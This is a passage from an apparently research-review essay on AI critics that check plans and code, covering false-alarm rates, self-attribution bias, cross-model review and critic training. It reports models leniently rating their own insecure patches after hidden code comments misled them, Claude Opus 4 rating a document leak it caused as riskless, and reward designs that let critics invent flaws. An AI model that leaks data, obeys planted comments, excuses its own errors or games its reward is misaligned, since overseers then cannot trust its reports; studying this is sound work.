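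The critics' tasks also differed between studies. At Amazon, each reviewer gave one verdict, and the correct verdict for half of the pairs was "accept". In the studies of pull requests, a critic writes several comments and succeeds if one of them describes the right problem. Writing more comments raises the share of bugs found, even if the critic is no better at recognising them. A detection rate of 33% is therefore hard to compare with the 23% of wrong implementations that Opus 5.5 rejected, because only the second figure is accompanied by a measure of how often the critic objected to sound code.

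## Why do critics object to sound plans, and what does it cost?

How often a critic rejects sound work can depend on what else the prompt asks it to write. Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 short programming exercises from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a correct and a buggy solution. Without running any tests, the models had to judge whether each solution met the written specification. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

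What Jin and Chen call "false negatives" are false alarms. These are the false-alarm rates under the three prompts, in that order:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 → 59 → 73% | 36 → 74 → 88% | 35 → 45 → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 → 34 → 36% | 59 → 56 → 62% | 40 → 40 → 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 → 23 → 34% | 35 → 35 → 40% | 25 → 23 → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 → 87 → 84% | 75 → 92 → 88% | 53 → 88 → 78% |
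| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36 → 31 → 49% | 61 → 48 → 74% | 40 → 33 → 63% |

Asking for a fix produced more false alarms than asking for a verdict alone, for every model and every collection. Asking for an explanation without a fix sharply raised the false-alarm rate for GPT-4o and Llama, lowered it for Mistral, and made no consistent difference for the other two models.

The third prompt also reduced missed flaws in nearly every case, but most models had few to begin with. On MBPP, it removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 missed flaws and added 267 false alarms, so J fell from 0.60 to about 0.12. J fell for every model on every collection.

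Gemini's increase may be due to chance, because its false-alarm rates in a second set of results for the third prompt were 20–30%, slightly lower than with the first prompt. The increases for GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral were about as large as before.

These results are consistent with the planning experiments in which critics improved by reasoning step by step, because those critics reasoned before giving a verdict. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could not affect it. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 responses, and in 93% of those GPT-4o rejected code that its explanation described as correct.

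### Where the false alarms come from

The third prompt may have suggested that the code was flawed, because it included instructions for a "no" but none for a "yes". Huang and colleagues also got worse results from a leading prompt than from a neutral one, but they used different models for the two prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

Critics also invent requirements. Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false alarms by their main reason:

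| Reason given for rejecting correct code | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48% |
| The code breaks a requirement that nobody stated | 14% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, such as the last item in a list | 13% |
| The critic misread the specification | 12% |
| Everything else, including style and speed | 13% |

A critic of the repaired phone-number migration would fall into the second group if it rejected the plan for not checking that every number was still in service. The largest group is harder to interpret because the critics often claimed a logic error without giving an input on which the code would fail. Jin and Chen suggest making critics supply such an input and quote the requirement that the code violates, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that a specification can have several valid readings, so some of the rejections may be defensible.

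Training is another possible cause, because it can reward a critic for finding something. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which discusses a trained critic's hallucinated bugs, notes that long critiques covering many points typically score higher on measures similar to recall. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) says that over-sensitivity is acceptable in the automated checks used to train code-writing models, but not in a reviewer whose comments people will read. Both papers make the explanation plausible, but Jin and Chen did not vary how their models were trained, so their study does not test it.

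Running the code can remove many false alarms. Whenever a critic rejected a program and supplied a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the exercise's own tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. The average false-alarm rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, and no model's rate of missed flaws rose by more than 2.5 percentage points.

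However, the exercise's own tests are close to an answer key. A team that already had such tests could run them on the original code. The method would be more useful if it worked with the generated tests alone, but Jin and Chen don't report results for that case.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Even without a special prompt, models differ widely in how readily they object. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with two experienced human reviewers in judging programming tasks for a benchmark. A task was flawed if its description was unclear or its tests didn't match the description.

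It is uncertain which error the published "false positive rate" measures. The text treats a flawed task as positive, but the rates fit a set of 216 positive tasks and 26 negative ones, so 89% of the tasks would have been flawed. That is possible if the sample was chosen for its problems. If "positive" meant a sound task instead, the two error rates would trade places:

| Reviewer | Recall / false alarms if "positive" means flawed | Recall / false alarms if "positive" means sound | J |
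|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% / 62% | 38% / 8% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% / 42% | 58% / 12% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 37% / 15% | 85% / 63% | 0.22 |
| Senior human reviewer | 99% / 31% | 69% / 1% | 0.68 |
| Lead human reviewer | 96% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 0.66 |

J is the same under both readings. Whichever of Claude and GPT-5 catches more flawed tasks also rejects far more sound ones. The human reviewers were better at telling flawed tasks from sound ones. The rates are rough because a single task in the smaller group shifts a rate by almost four percentage points.

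Wang and colleagues emphasise that the models' precision, 93–95%, was close to the humans' 96%. But a reviewer that labelled every task positive would have a precision of 89%, so comparing precision hides most of the difference between the models and the humans.

Instructions can make a critic catch more problems at the risk of more false alarms, or the reverse. Trębacz and colleagues did this with guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Better information can improve both. When they gave GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Access alone isn't enough, though, since the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment had similar access and still did poorly.

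### An accurate critic that made agents worse

A critic can score well on a test and still lower the success rate of the agent it supervises. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict, at each step of an agent's work, whether the attempt would fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a critic gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen example from a failed attempt than to one from a successful attempt. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

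When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, the program intervened, up to three times per task. It either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The researchers ran each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four variants.

They tested three agents on questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), tasks for a general assistant (GAIA) and simulated household chores (ALFWorld):

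| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic, range over four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
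| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points, while the best variant for GLM had no effect. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld (p = 0.014), which Vasudev and colleagues treat as evidence of the direction of the effect rather than its size.

MiniMax's loss on HotPotQA means that the interventions caused at least 40% of the attempts that would have succeeded to fail. The share of its attempts that ended without any answer rose from 3% to 46%. This can happen even when the agent has the right answer immediately, as Qwen did when asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, so the agent began a search, which triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. According to Vasudev and colleagues,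 all the harm came from interrupting agents that would have been right within their first step or two.

A critic with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at a particular threshold. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without the critic. With the critic, 78 questions drew at least three interventions. These must have included at least 36 of those 58, a false-alarm rate of at least 62%. In a related test, Qwen answered 51% of questions correctly with the critic's interventions, 49% with interventions at random moments, and 57% with none.

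The critic's score can also reflect how hard the task is. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes this point about coding agents and recommends comparing attempts at the same task. A critic that has only learned to recognise hard tasks will rank failures well, but interrupting the agent won't make those tasks easier.

Even perfect prediction of failures would have helped only a little. When Vasudev and colleagues counted only the interventions on attempts that would otherwise have failed, success on HotPotQA rose by 4 to 8 points, because the agents seldom turned a failure into a success. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation tailored to the situation had mixed results, raising Qwen's success from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowering MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

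These interventions were simple, and the critic was very small. A stronger critic that identified a real flaw might do less damage, although a critic with 23 times as many parameters, trained on the same data, was no better at predicting failure.

### The break-even point

Whether a critic helps depends on how often the agent would have succeeded anyway. Let s be the success rate without the critic, r the critic's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Let c be the share of caught failures that the agent then repairs, and d the share of wrongly flagged successes that it then breaks. With r = 0.8, f = 0.1, c = 0.3 and d = 0.4, the results for 1,000 tasks are:

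| | s = 0.9 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without the critic | 100 | 600 |
| Caught by the critic | 80 | 480 |
| Repaired | 24 | 144 |
| Would succeed without the critic | 900 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Broken | 36 | 16 |
| Net change | −12 (−1.2 points) | +128 (+12.8 points) |

In general, the gain is the share of tasks that fail, are caught and then repaired. The loss is the share that would succeed but are flagged and then broken:

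net change = (1 − s) · r · c − s · f · d

The two terms are equal when s = rc / (rc + fd), which is 0.24 / 0.28, or about 86%. If the agent already succeeds more often than that, this critic does harm, even though its J is 0.7.

The result depends heavily on d. After the random rejections in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents that stayed in the same conversation broke only about 2% of their correct code. With d = 0.02, the critic in the table would gain 2.2 points at s = 0.9, though false alarms that broke nothing would still waste work.

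Vasudev and colleagues use a shorter formula. With p for the failure rate without the critic, R for the share of failures that become successes, and D for the share of successes that become failures, it is:

net change = p · R − (1 − p) · D

The critic helps if p is greater than D / (R + D), which is the same condition with p = 1 − s, R = rc and D = fd. The shorter version is easier to measure because it needs only the results of the same tasks with and without the critic. The longer version helps to find a remedy because it separates f from d. A higher threshold for objecting reduces f, and requiring the agent to check an objection before acting on it might reduce d.

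Both versions count every difference between two runs as an effect of the critic, but agents also succeed and fail by chance. On HotPotQA, always picking the better of two attempts would have raised success by 7 to 11 points without any intervention. These chance differences largely cancel out in the net change, but they inflate the estimates of R and D.

Vasudev and colleagues propose measuring p, R and D in a pilot of about 50 tasks before switching a critic on. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, p was 89%, R about 12% and D about 56%. p was above the resulting threshold of 82%, which predicted a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks showed one.

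This is encouraging but rests on one real prediction. If R and D come from the same runs as the result, the formula matches the result by definition. The estimate of D was also rough, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time has only five or six successes per 50 tasks. The paper's counts for HotPotQA and GAIA also don't match its main results. It reports 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, but no variant raised GLM's average success on either set.

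### The people who read the objections

People who receive many false alarms may stop reading the objections. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) · cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) · cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour. A comment about a flaw that would waste 20 hours is worth making if it has more than a 5% chance of being right. If the flaw would waste only 40 minutes, the chance must be above about 86%. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a reviewer that raises too many.

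Some survey evidence supports this concern. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 45% of the developers surveyed frequently saw AI comments that the code's author had not responded to, and 11% had scaled back AI review. One developer said that early versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". But these figures don't separate false alarms from other kinds of noise, such as trivial or badly timed comments, which authors may also ignore.

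Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, cite earlier research on a "cry-wolf effect", in which people respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. Their own data are on how often people approve AI-written code, not on this effect. A direct test would vary a critic's false-alarm rate and measure how often its readers dismiss a correct objection.

In OpenAI's deployment, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, so people don't always ignore a critic. This figure doesn't measure precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or change sound code in response to a false alarm.

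## Is an independent critic better than the plan's own author?

An independent critic can differ from the plan's author in several ways. The shop could have the model that planned the phone-number migration review the plan in a fresh session, or it could use another model of similar ability, a stronger model, or a critic with information that the author lacked.

| What changes | What this could fix | What remains |
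|---|---|---|
| The session | The model treats its earlier decisions as settled | The same training and the same gaps in knowledge |
| The model | Gaps peculiar to the author's model | Mistakes that most models make |
| The capability | Flaws too subtle for the author to notice | Flaws that no critic could see in the plan alone |
| The information | Flaws that depend on facts the author didn't have | Poor reasoning about the known facts |

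Most comparisons between an independent critic and the plan's author change several things at once. A person who pastes a plan from one company's chatbot into another's gets a new session, a new model, probably a different level of ability, and often a critic that knows less about the task. If that critic finds more flaws, it's hard to tell which change was responsible.

### The same error in two places

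Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* comes close to changing only where a wrong answer appears. In one version, the user's message contains a question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer begins the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

Some of the questions are trivial, such as which letter comes after A, with the answer C. Others are school mathematics problems with a planted mistake in the reasoning, or harder problems with a mistake that a language model really made. Tsui counted how often the model still reached the right answer and defined the blind spot as:

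blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). A blind spot of 0 would mean that it corrected the errors equally often in both places.

The average over 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Tsui also tried adding the single word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. These are the average shares of errors that the 14 models corrected:

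| Questions | In the model's own reply | In its own reply, followed by "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Tsui attributes their failure to training data that rarely shows anyone changing course mid-answer. In the collections he examined for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while most collections written by reasoning models contain dozens per example. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot.

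The 64.5% is a poor estimate of how much worse a model is at criticising its own plans than someone else's. In the first column of the table, nobody had asked the model to check anything, whereas a user who sends a wrong answer is close to asking for a correction. A request to criticise an earlier plan falls between the two. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

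The models' natural mistakes were also much harder to correct. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and failed to correct, then presented each one in a user's message to the model that had made it. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh session would therefore have fixed few of these answers, although larger models might do better.

### Rating a patch in an old conversation or a new one

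*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to plan review. Models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) and then rated them in the same reply, in the next turn of the conversation, or in a fresh session where the patch appeared in the user's message.

GPT-5 was better at telling its own correct patches from its incorrect ones when it rated them in a fresh session (AUROC 0.99) than in the turn after it wrote them (0.92) or in the same reply (0.89). The drop came mostly from higher ratings for incorrect patches. Another test used insecure patches that the model had written after being misled by comments hidden in the code. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when they judged it as their own earlier work.

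In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh session, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them. Large shifts toward a higher rating in the original conversation were five to ten times less common.

The leniency mostly disappeared from the code reviews when another model had written the patch, even if the conversation presented the patch as the critic's own. Testing a critic on a fixed set of examples can therefore miss the problem. Moving the patch into a new conversation avoids this leniency and takes very little effort.

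Khullar and colleagues, unlike Tsui, found the bias in reasoning models too, and letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer had no consistent effect. However, an AUROC of 0.99 is hard to reconcile with the nearly useless verdicts in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. The results are better evidence that an old conversation makes a critic lenient than of how well a critic does in a new one.

### Does a fresh session find more errors?

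A critic could become stricter in a fresh session without noticing anything new, so *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) counted the errors the critic found. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Copies of the same model reviewed them either in the original session or in a fresh session that contained only the finished text.

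In the revised version of the paper, the F1 score averages 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.26). The fresh session scored higher only in the first of the three runs, with 37.2% against 25.7%. The paper's first version, from March 2026, reported a clear advantage for the fresh session based on that run.

Even the smaller difference depends on which runs are included. Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because 92% of its objections appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and he could not confirm that a model had produced them. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage would be significant (p = 0.043). The records for the other same-model runs contain no raw model output either.

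The language of the reviews also complicates the comparison. Most fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session ones were in Korean, while the scoring program searched for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors. This could have lowered the fresh-session scores, but Claude may also review better in English, which would have raised them.

After the revision, a review in a fresh session still scored higher than a second review in the original session, 28.6% against 21.7%. But the prompt Song gives for the second review told the model that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. This would steer it away from errors it had already found and encourage doubtful objections, so the prompt may explain as much of the difference as the session does.

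These results don't necessarily contradict those of Khullar and colleagues, who asked for a rating, while Song asked for a list of errors under five headings. Either session may find much the same errors when asked for a specific list, and a fresh session may matter most for the decision to approve.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model can also be lenient with its own writing in a fresh session if it recognises the text or favours its style. Self-preference is the tendency to rate one's own output above comparable output by others. In tests on summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that models which were better at this also favoured their own text more. A later explanation, which Khullar and colleagues attribute to Wataoka and colleagues, is that models give higher scores to text that is unsurprising to them, as their own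 text is.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that the early tests, including the one on summaries, make the best models look the most biased. When a strong model is compared with a weak one, it should prefer its own answers because they are better, but the tests count this preference as bias.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing texts that were about equally predictable to the judge. Some self-preference remained. On a scale where 1 means none, it was 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions. It was also stronger when the judge recognised the text as its own. The comparison works only for the most predictable quarter of the texts, because a judge's own output is usually predictable to it.

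*Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested the effect of the author's name, rather than the plan's style, by having four models score sets of computer-security measures with the authors' names switched. Over 108 comparisons, a model's score did not change on average when its own name was on the set.

A critic that favors its own work can still be just as good at telling good work from bad. If it overrates its own sound and flawed plans equally, a stricter threshold for its own work corrects the bias. A different critic is more useful if the author's model can't detect the flaw at all.

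### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose two critics each find 40 of 100 flaws. Together they find:

joint recall = recall of A + recall of B − share that both find

| Overlap | Found by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the same flaws | 40 | 40 |
| They find flaws independently | 16 | 64 |
| They never find the same flaw | 0 | 80 |

Two critics are statistically independent if one finding a flaw doesn't change the probability that the other finds it. If each finds 40% of the flaws, the share found by both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. A second critic that misses the same flaws as the first adds nothing to recall.

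Adding a second critic can do harm, because false alarms add up too. Suppose each critic catches 40% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and the program rejects a plan if either critic objects. If all their verdicts are independent, recall rises from 40% to 64% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 19%, so J (recall minus the false-alarm rate) rises from 0.30 to 0.45. If the critics catch the same flaws but their false alarms are independent, recall stays at 40% and J falls to 0.21, which makes the pair worse than either critic alone.

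Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues analysed more than 350 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, as Song reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). With four options per question, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

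Models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers, which is a reason to choose a critic from another company. But more accurate models also shared more errors, so two leading models may have more errors in common than two weak ones. Some of these shared errors may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Part of this correlation may reflect the questions rather than the models, because an unexpected outcome will make almost any forecaster wrong in the same direction.

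*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had models judge solutions written by themselves, by related models and by models from other families. Models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from related models. The more a critic's own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more often it accepted that model's wrong solutions, even when the two came from different families. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions and the most from having a model from another family check them.

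### Two reviews by one model or by two

Song's October 2026 study adds outside critics to the same 150 planted errors. There were ten review conditions, each with three runs over the 30 texts, for a total of 900 sessions. These are the averages for critics that saw only the finished text:

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
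| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

No outside critic's F1 score differed significantly from Claude's. The precision figures are probably too low, because correct objections to errors nobody planted counted as false alarms.

Pairs of reviews differed more. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, but this was not significantly different from the 82 that the mixed pair found in the same texts.

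It is unclear whether the mixed pair did well because its critics were different or because one of them was stronger. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in one review, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so any second Claude review found far fewer errors than the GPT-5.4 review that replaced it.

Results also vary widely between runs, and the headline figures are the best case for both kinds of pair. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

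The overlap between reviews suggests that using a different model somewhat changed which errors were found. When Claude reviewed twice in fresh sessions, both reviews caught 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. That overlap was 37–46% between Claude and an outside model. It was 60% between Claude in a fresh session and Claude in the original one, so changing only the session didn't seem to change which errors Claude noticed. Overlap is weak evidence here because it also falls when reviewers have different detection rates.

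Claude and GPT-5.4 were also not statistically independent. In the mixed pair, they found 37% and 43% of the errors separately. Independent critics with those rates would have found 64% together, but this pair found 57%. Adding a third critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only to 58%.

An outside model has its own gaps in knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the outside critics' 1,995 false alarms to such gaps, and in most of these the critic claimed that a feature or tool linked to the author's model did not exist. A critic of the migration might reject a sound script because it uses a database command newer than the critic's training data.

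The benefit may also depend on the material. Every outside critic scored higher than every Claude condition on the tutorials, but Claude in a fresh session had the highest score on code. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Song is the study's only author, and his two papers are preprints without formal peer review. The scoring program could credit an objection that named the right line but misdescribed the flaw, and nobody checked the program's decisions by hand. GPT-5.4 could also read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, but he found no sign that the model had read the answer key. When he repeated the comparison on an older public collection of reviews, the mixed pair showed no detectable advantage.

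### A stronger critic

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang and colleagues), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems, then reviewed their own programs and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything. It had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

| Author | Passed without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
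|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Review by a different model did not always improve the drafts. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. It broke 12% of Claude's working programs, sometimes by discarding a sound method and starting again, and Claude's drafts had only ten failures for it to fix. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts produced just six more passing programs than GPT-5.5's review of its own.

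Claude, the stronger model, was also more useful as the author than as the reviewer. Working alone, it passed more tests than GPT-5.5 did with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost (23 cents per problem against 44). As a reviewer, Claude rewrote programs, so it may have solved some problems again instead of finding the flaw. At least one of its fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the scoring program from reading the answer.

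Xiang and colleagues tested only two models, so they can't separate the effect of the direction of review from that of the difference in ability. They suggest that reviewers should first decide whether a draft needs any change. This matters most when the strongest available model has written the plan, because any outside critic is weaker than the author. The critic's objections may still be worth reading, but somebody should check them before changing the plan.

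The evidence is strongest for using a fresh session when a model has to approve or reject its own work. The evidence that a fresh session finds more flaws is weaker. A second model finds some errors that the first one misses, but nobody has yet shown how much of that gain comes from the second model being different rather than more capable. An experiment to measure this would need several author models and several critic models of similar ability, with every combination tested both in the session where the plan was written and in a fresh one.

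None of these changes gives the critic facts it lacks. In Song's study, withholding the original request made little difference to GPT-5.4, presumably because most of the planted errors were visible in the text itself. But neither a fresh copy of the author nor the strongest outside model can find a flaw like the stopped delivery messages from the six steps alone.

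## Does training make better critics?

Most of the critics described so far were general-purpose models prompted to find flaws. Developers can also train a model specifically to critique. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example critiques. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own critiques, a program or another model gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely.

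### Critiques for human readers

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on critiques that people had written of short summaries. Reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary listed about 50% more flaws than reviewers without help. When a summary's writer had hidden a flaw on purpose, reviewers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' objections valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers' objections, so the help added few false alarms. But reviewers were supposed to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so the critiques may have helped partly by covering passages they had skipped.

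Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can recognise flaws that it doesn't state. They had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's estimate of whether each summary was flawed. The other used the model's written critiques, with people judging how serious each valid objection was. If choosing by the estimates gives better summaries, the estimates contain information that the critiques leave out.

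This was the case for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap did not shrink as models became more capable. GPT-4 seems to show a similar gap on Blocksworld plans, where it rejected most of the flawed plans but correctly explained what was wrong with very few. But the estimates may also draw on clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of a person who often makes mistakes.

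### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. The training used reinforcement learning from human ratings:

1. A paid programmer inserts a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it as if reporting it in a code review. The programmer also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
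2. The same programmer ranks four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the bug description.
3. Another model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the critic is in use, a search program repeatedly makes it quote a passage and comment on it, keeping the most promising versions. The program then chooses among 28 critiques.

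Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they knew of a specific inserted bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without code containing inserted bugs did much worse.

The search program chooses the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + k · number of passages criticised

where k sets how much thoroughness counts. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 with two comments and another scores 0.7 with five. The short one wins at k = 0, and the long one wins at k = 0.2, by 1.7 to 1.4. A higher k finds more bugs but also produces more invented problems, and a team can change it without retraining the critic.

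Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid programmers 63% of the time on code with bugs ChatGPT had made on its own. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each task. CriticGPT and ChatGPT without the extra training both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did, so the comparison with people is weak evidence of what the training achieved. Better evidence comes from a rough extrapolation in the paper, which suggests that a model without the extra training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

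Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more thorough critiques than programmers working alone. They reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than the programmers without its help.

OpenAI then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. People who reviewed the answers it flagged confirmed a serious problem in 24% of them. Without a critique, a second rater found an equally serious problem in 6% of "flawless" answers. This is encouraging evidence of transfer beyond code, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers and comes from raters who had read CriticGPT's objection.

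CriticGPT learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Before the search step was applied, it could also be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. An early version didn't help people choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to hard competition problems.

The answers that CriticGPT reviewed averaged only 300 to 400 tokens. Cuadron and Gupta later had reviewers judge changes to whole projects, and even the best models of 2026 did badly. Many newer training methods replace human ratings with an automatic reward. This is cheaper and avoids teaching the critic to please its raters, which is one possible source of sycophancy.

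### What each reward can encourage

A reward is a stand-in for good criticism, and a critic can often score well in some other way.

| What earns the reward | What it can encourage | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is correct | Invented flaws, or the same verdict every time | Check the objections and balance the examples |
| The revision is correct | Leaving every draft alone, objecting to everything, or vague advice | Reward the verdict as well |
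| The model's own second attempt is correct | A good first attempt followed by no changes | Add a bonus for improvement |
| A second model confirms the objections | Mistakes that both models share | Have experts check a sample |

*SWE-Critix* (2026) uses the first kind of reward. A critic judges a coding agent's finished run and receives +1 if its verdict agrees with the tests and −1 if it doesn't. The reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons, so a critic that invents a flaw still receives +1 if its verdict is right.

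The share of flawed plans in the training data also matters. Suppose 90% of the plans are sound, and a critic gains 1 point for each correct verdict and loses 1 for each wrong one. A critic that approves everything averages 0.8 points per plan. A critic that catches 80% of the flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones is right 89% of the time and averages 0.78. Training would therefore slightly favour the critic that approves everything, unless the developers balanced the examples or gave missed flaws more weight.

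The second kind of reward measures whether the criticism leads to a better result. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, had a fixed model write a program, the critic criticise it, and the first model revise it. The critic earned 1 if the revision passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training compared several critiques of the same program:

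advantage of a critique = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training made critiques with a positive advantage more likely. When all or none of the critiques of a program led to success, the critic learned nothing from that program.

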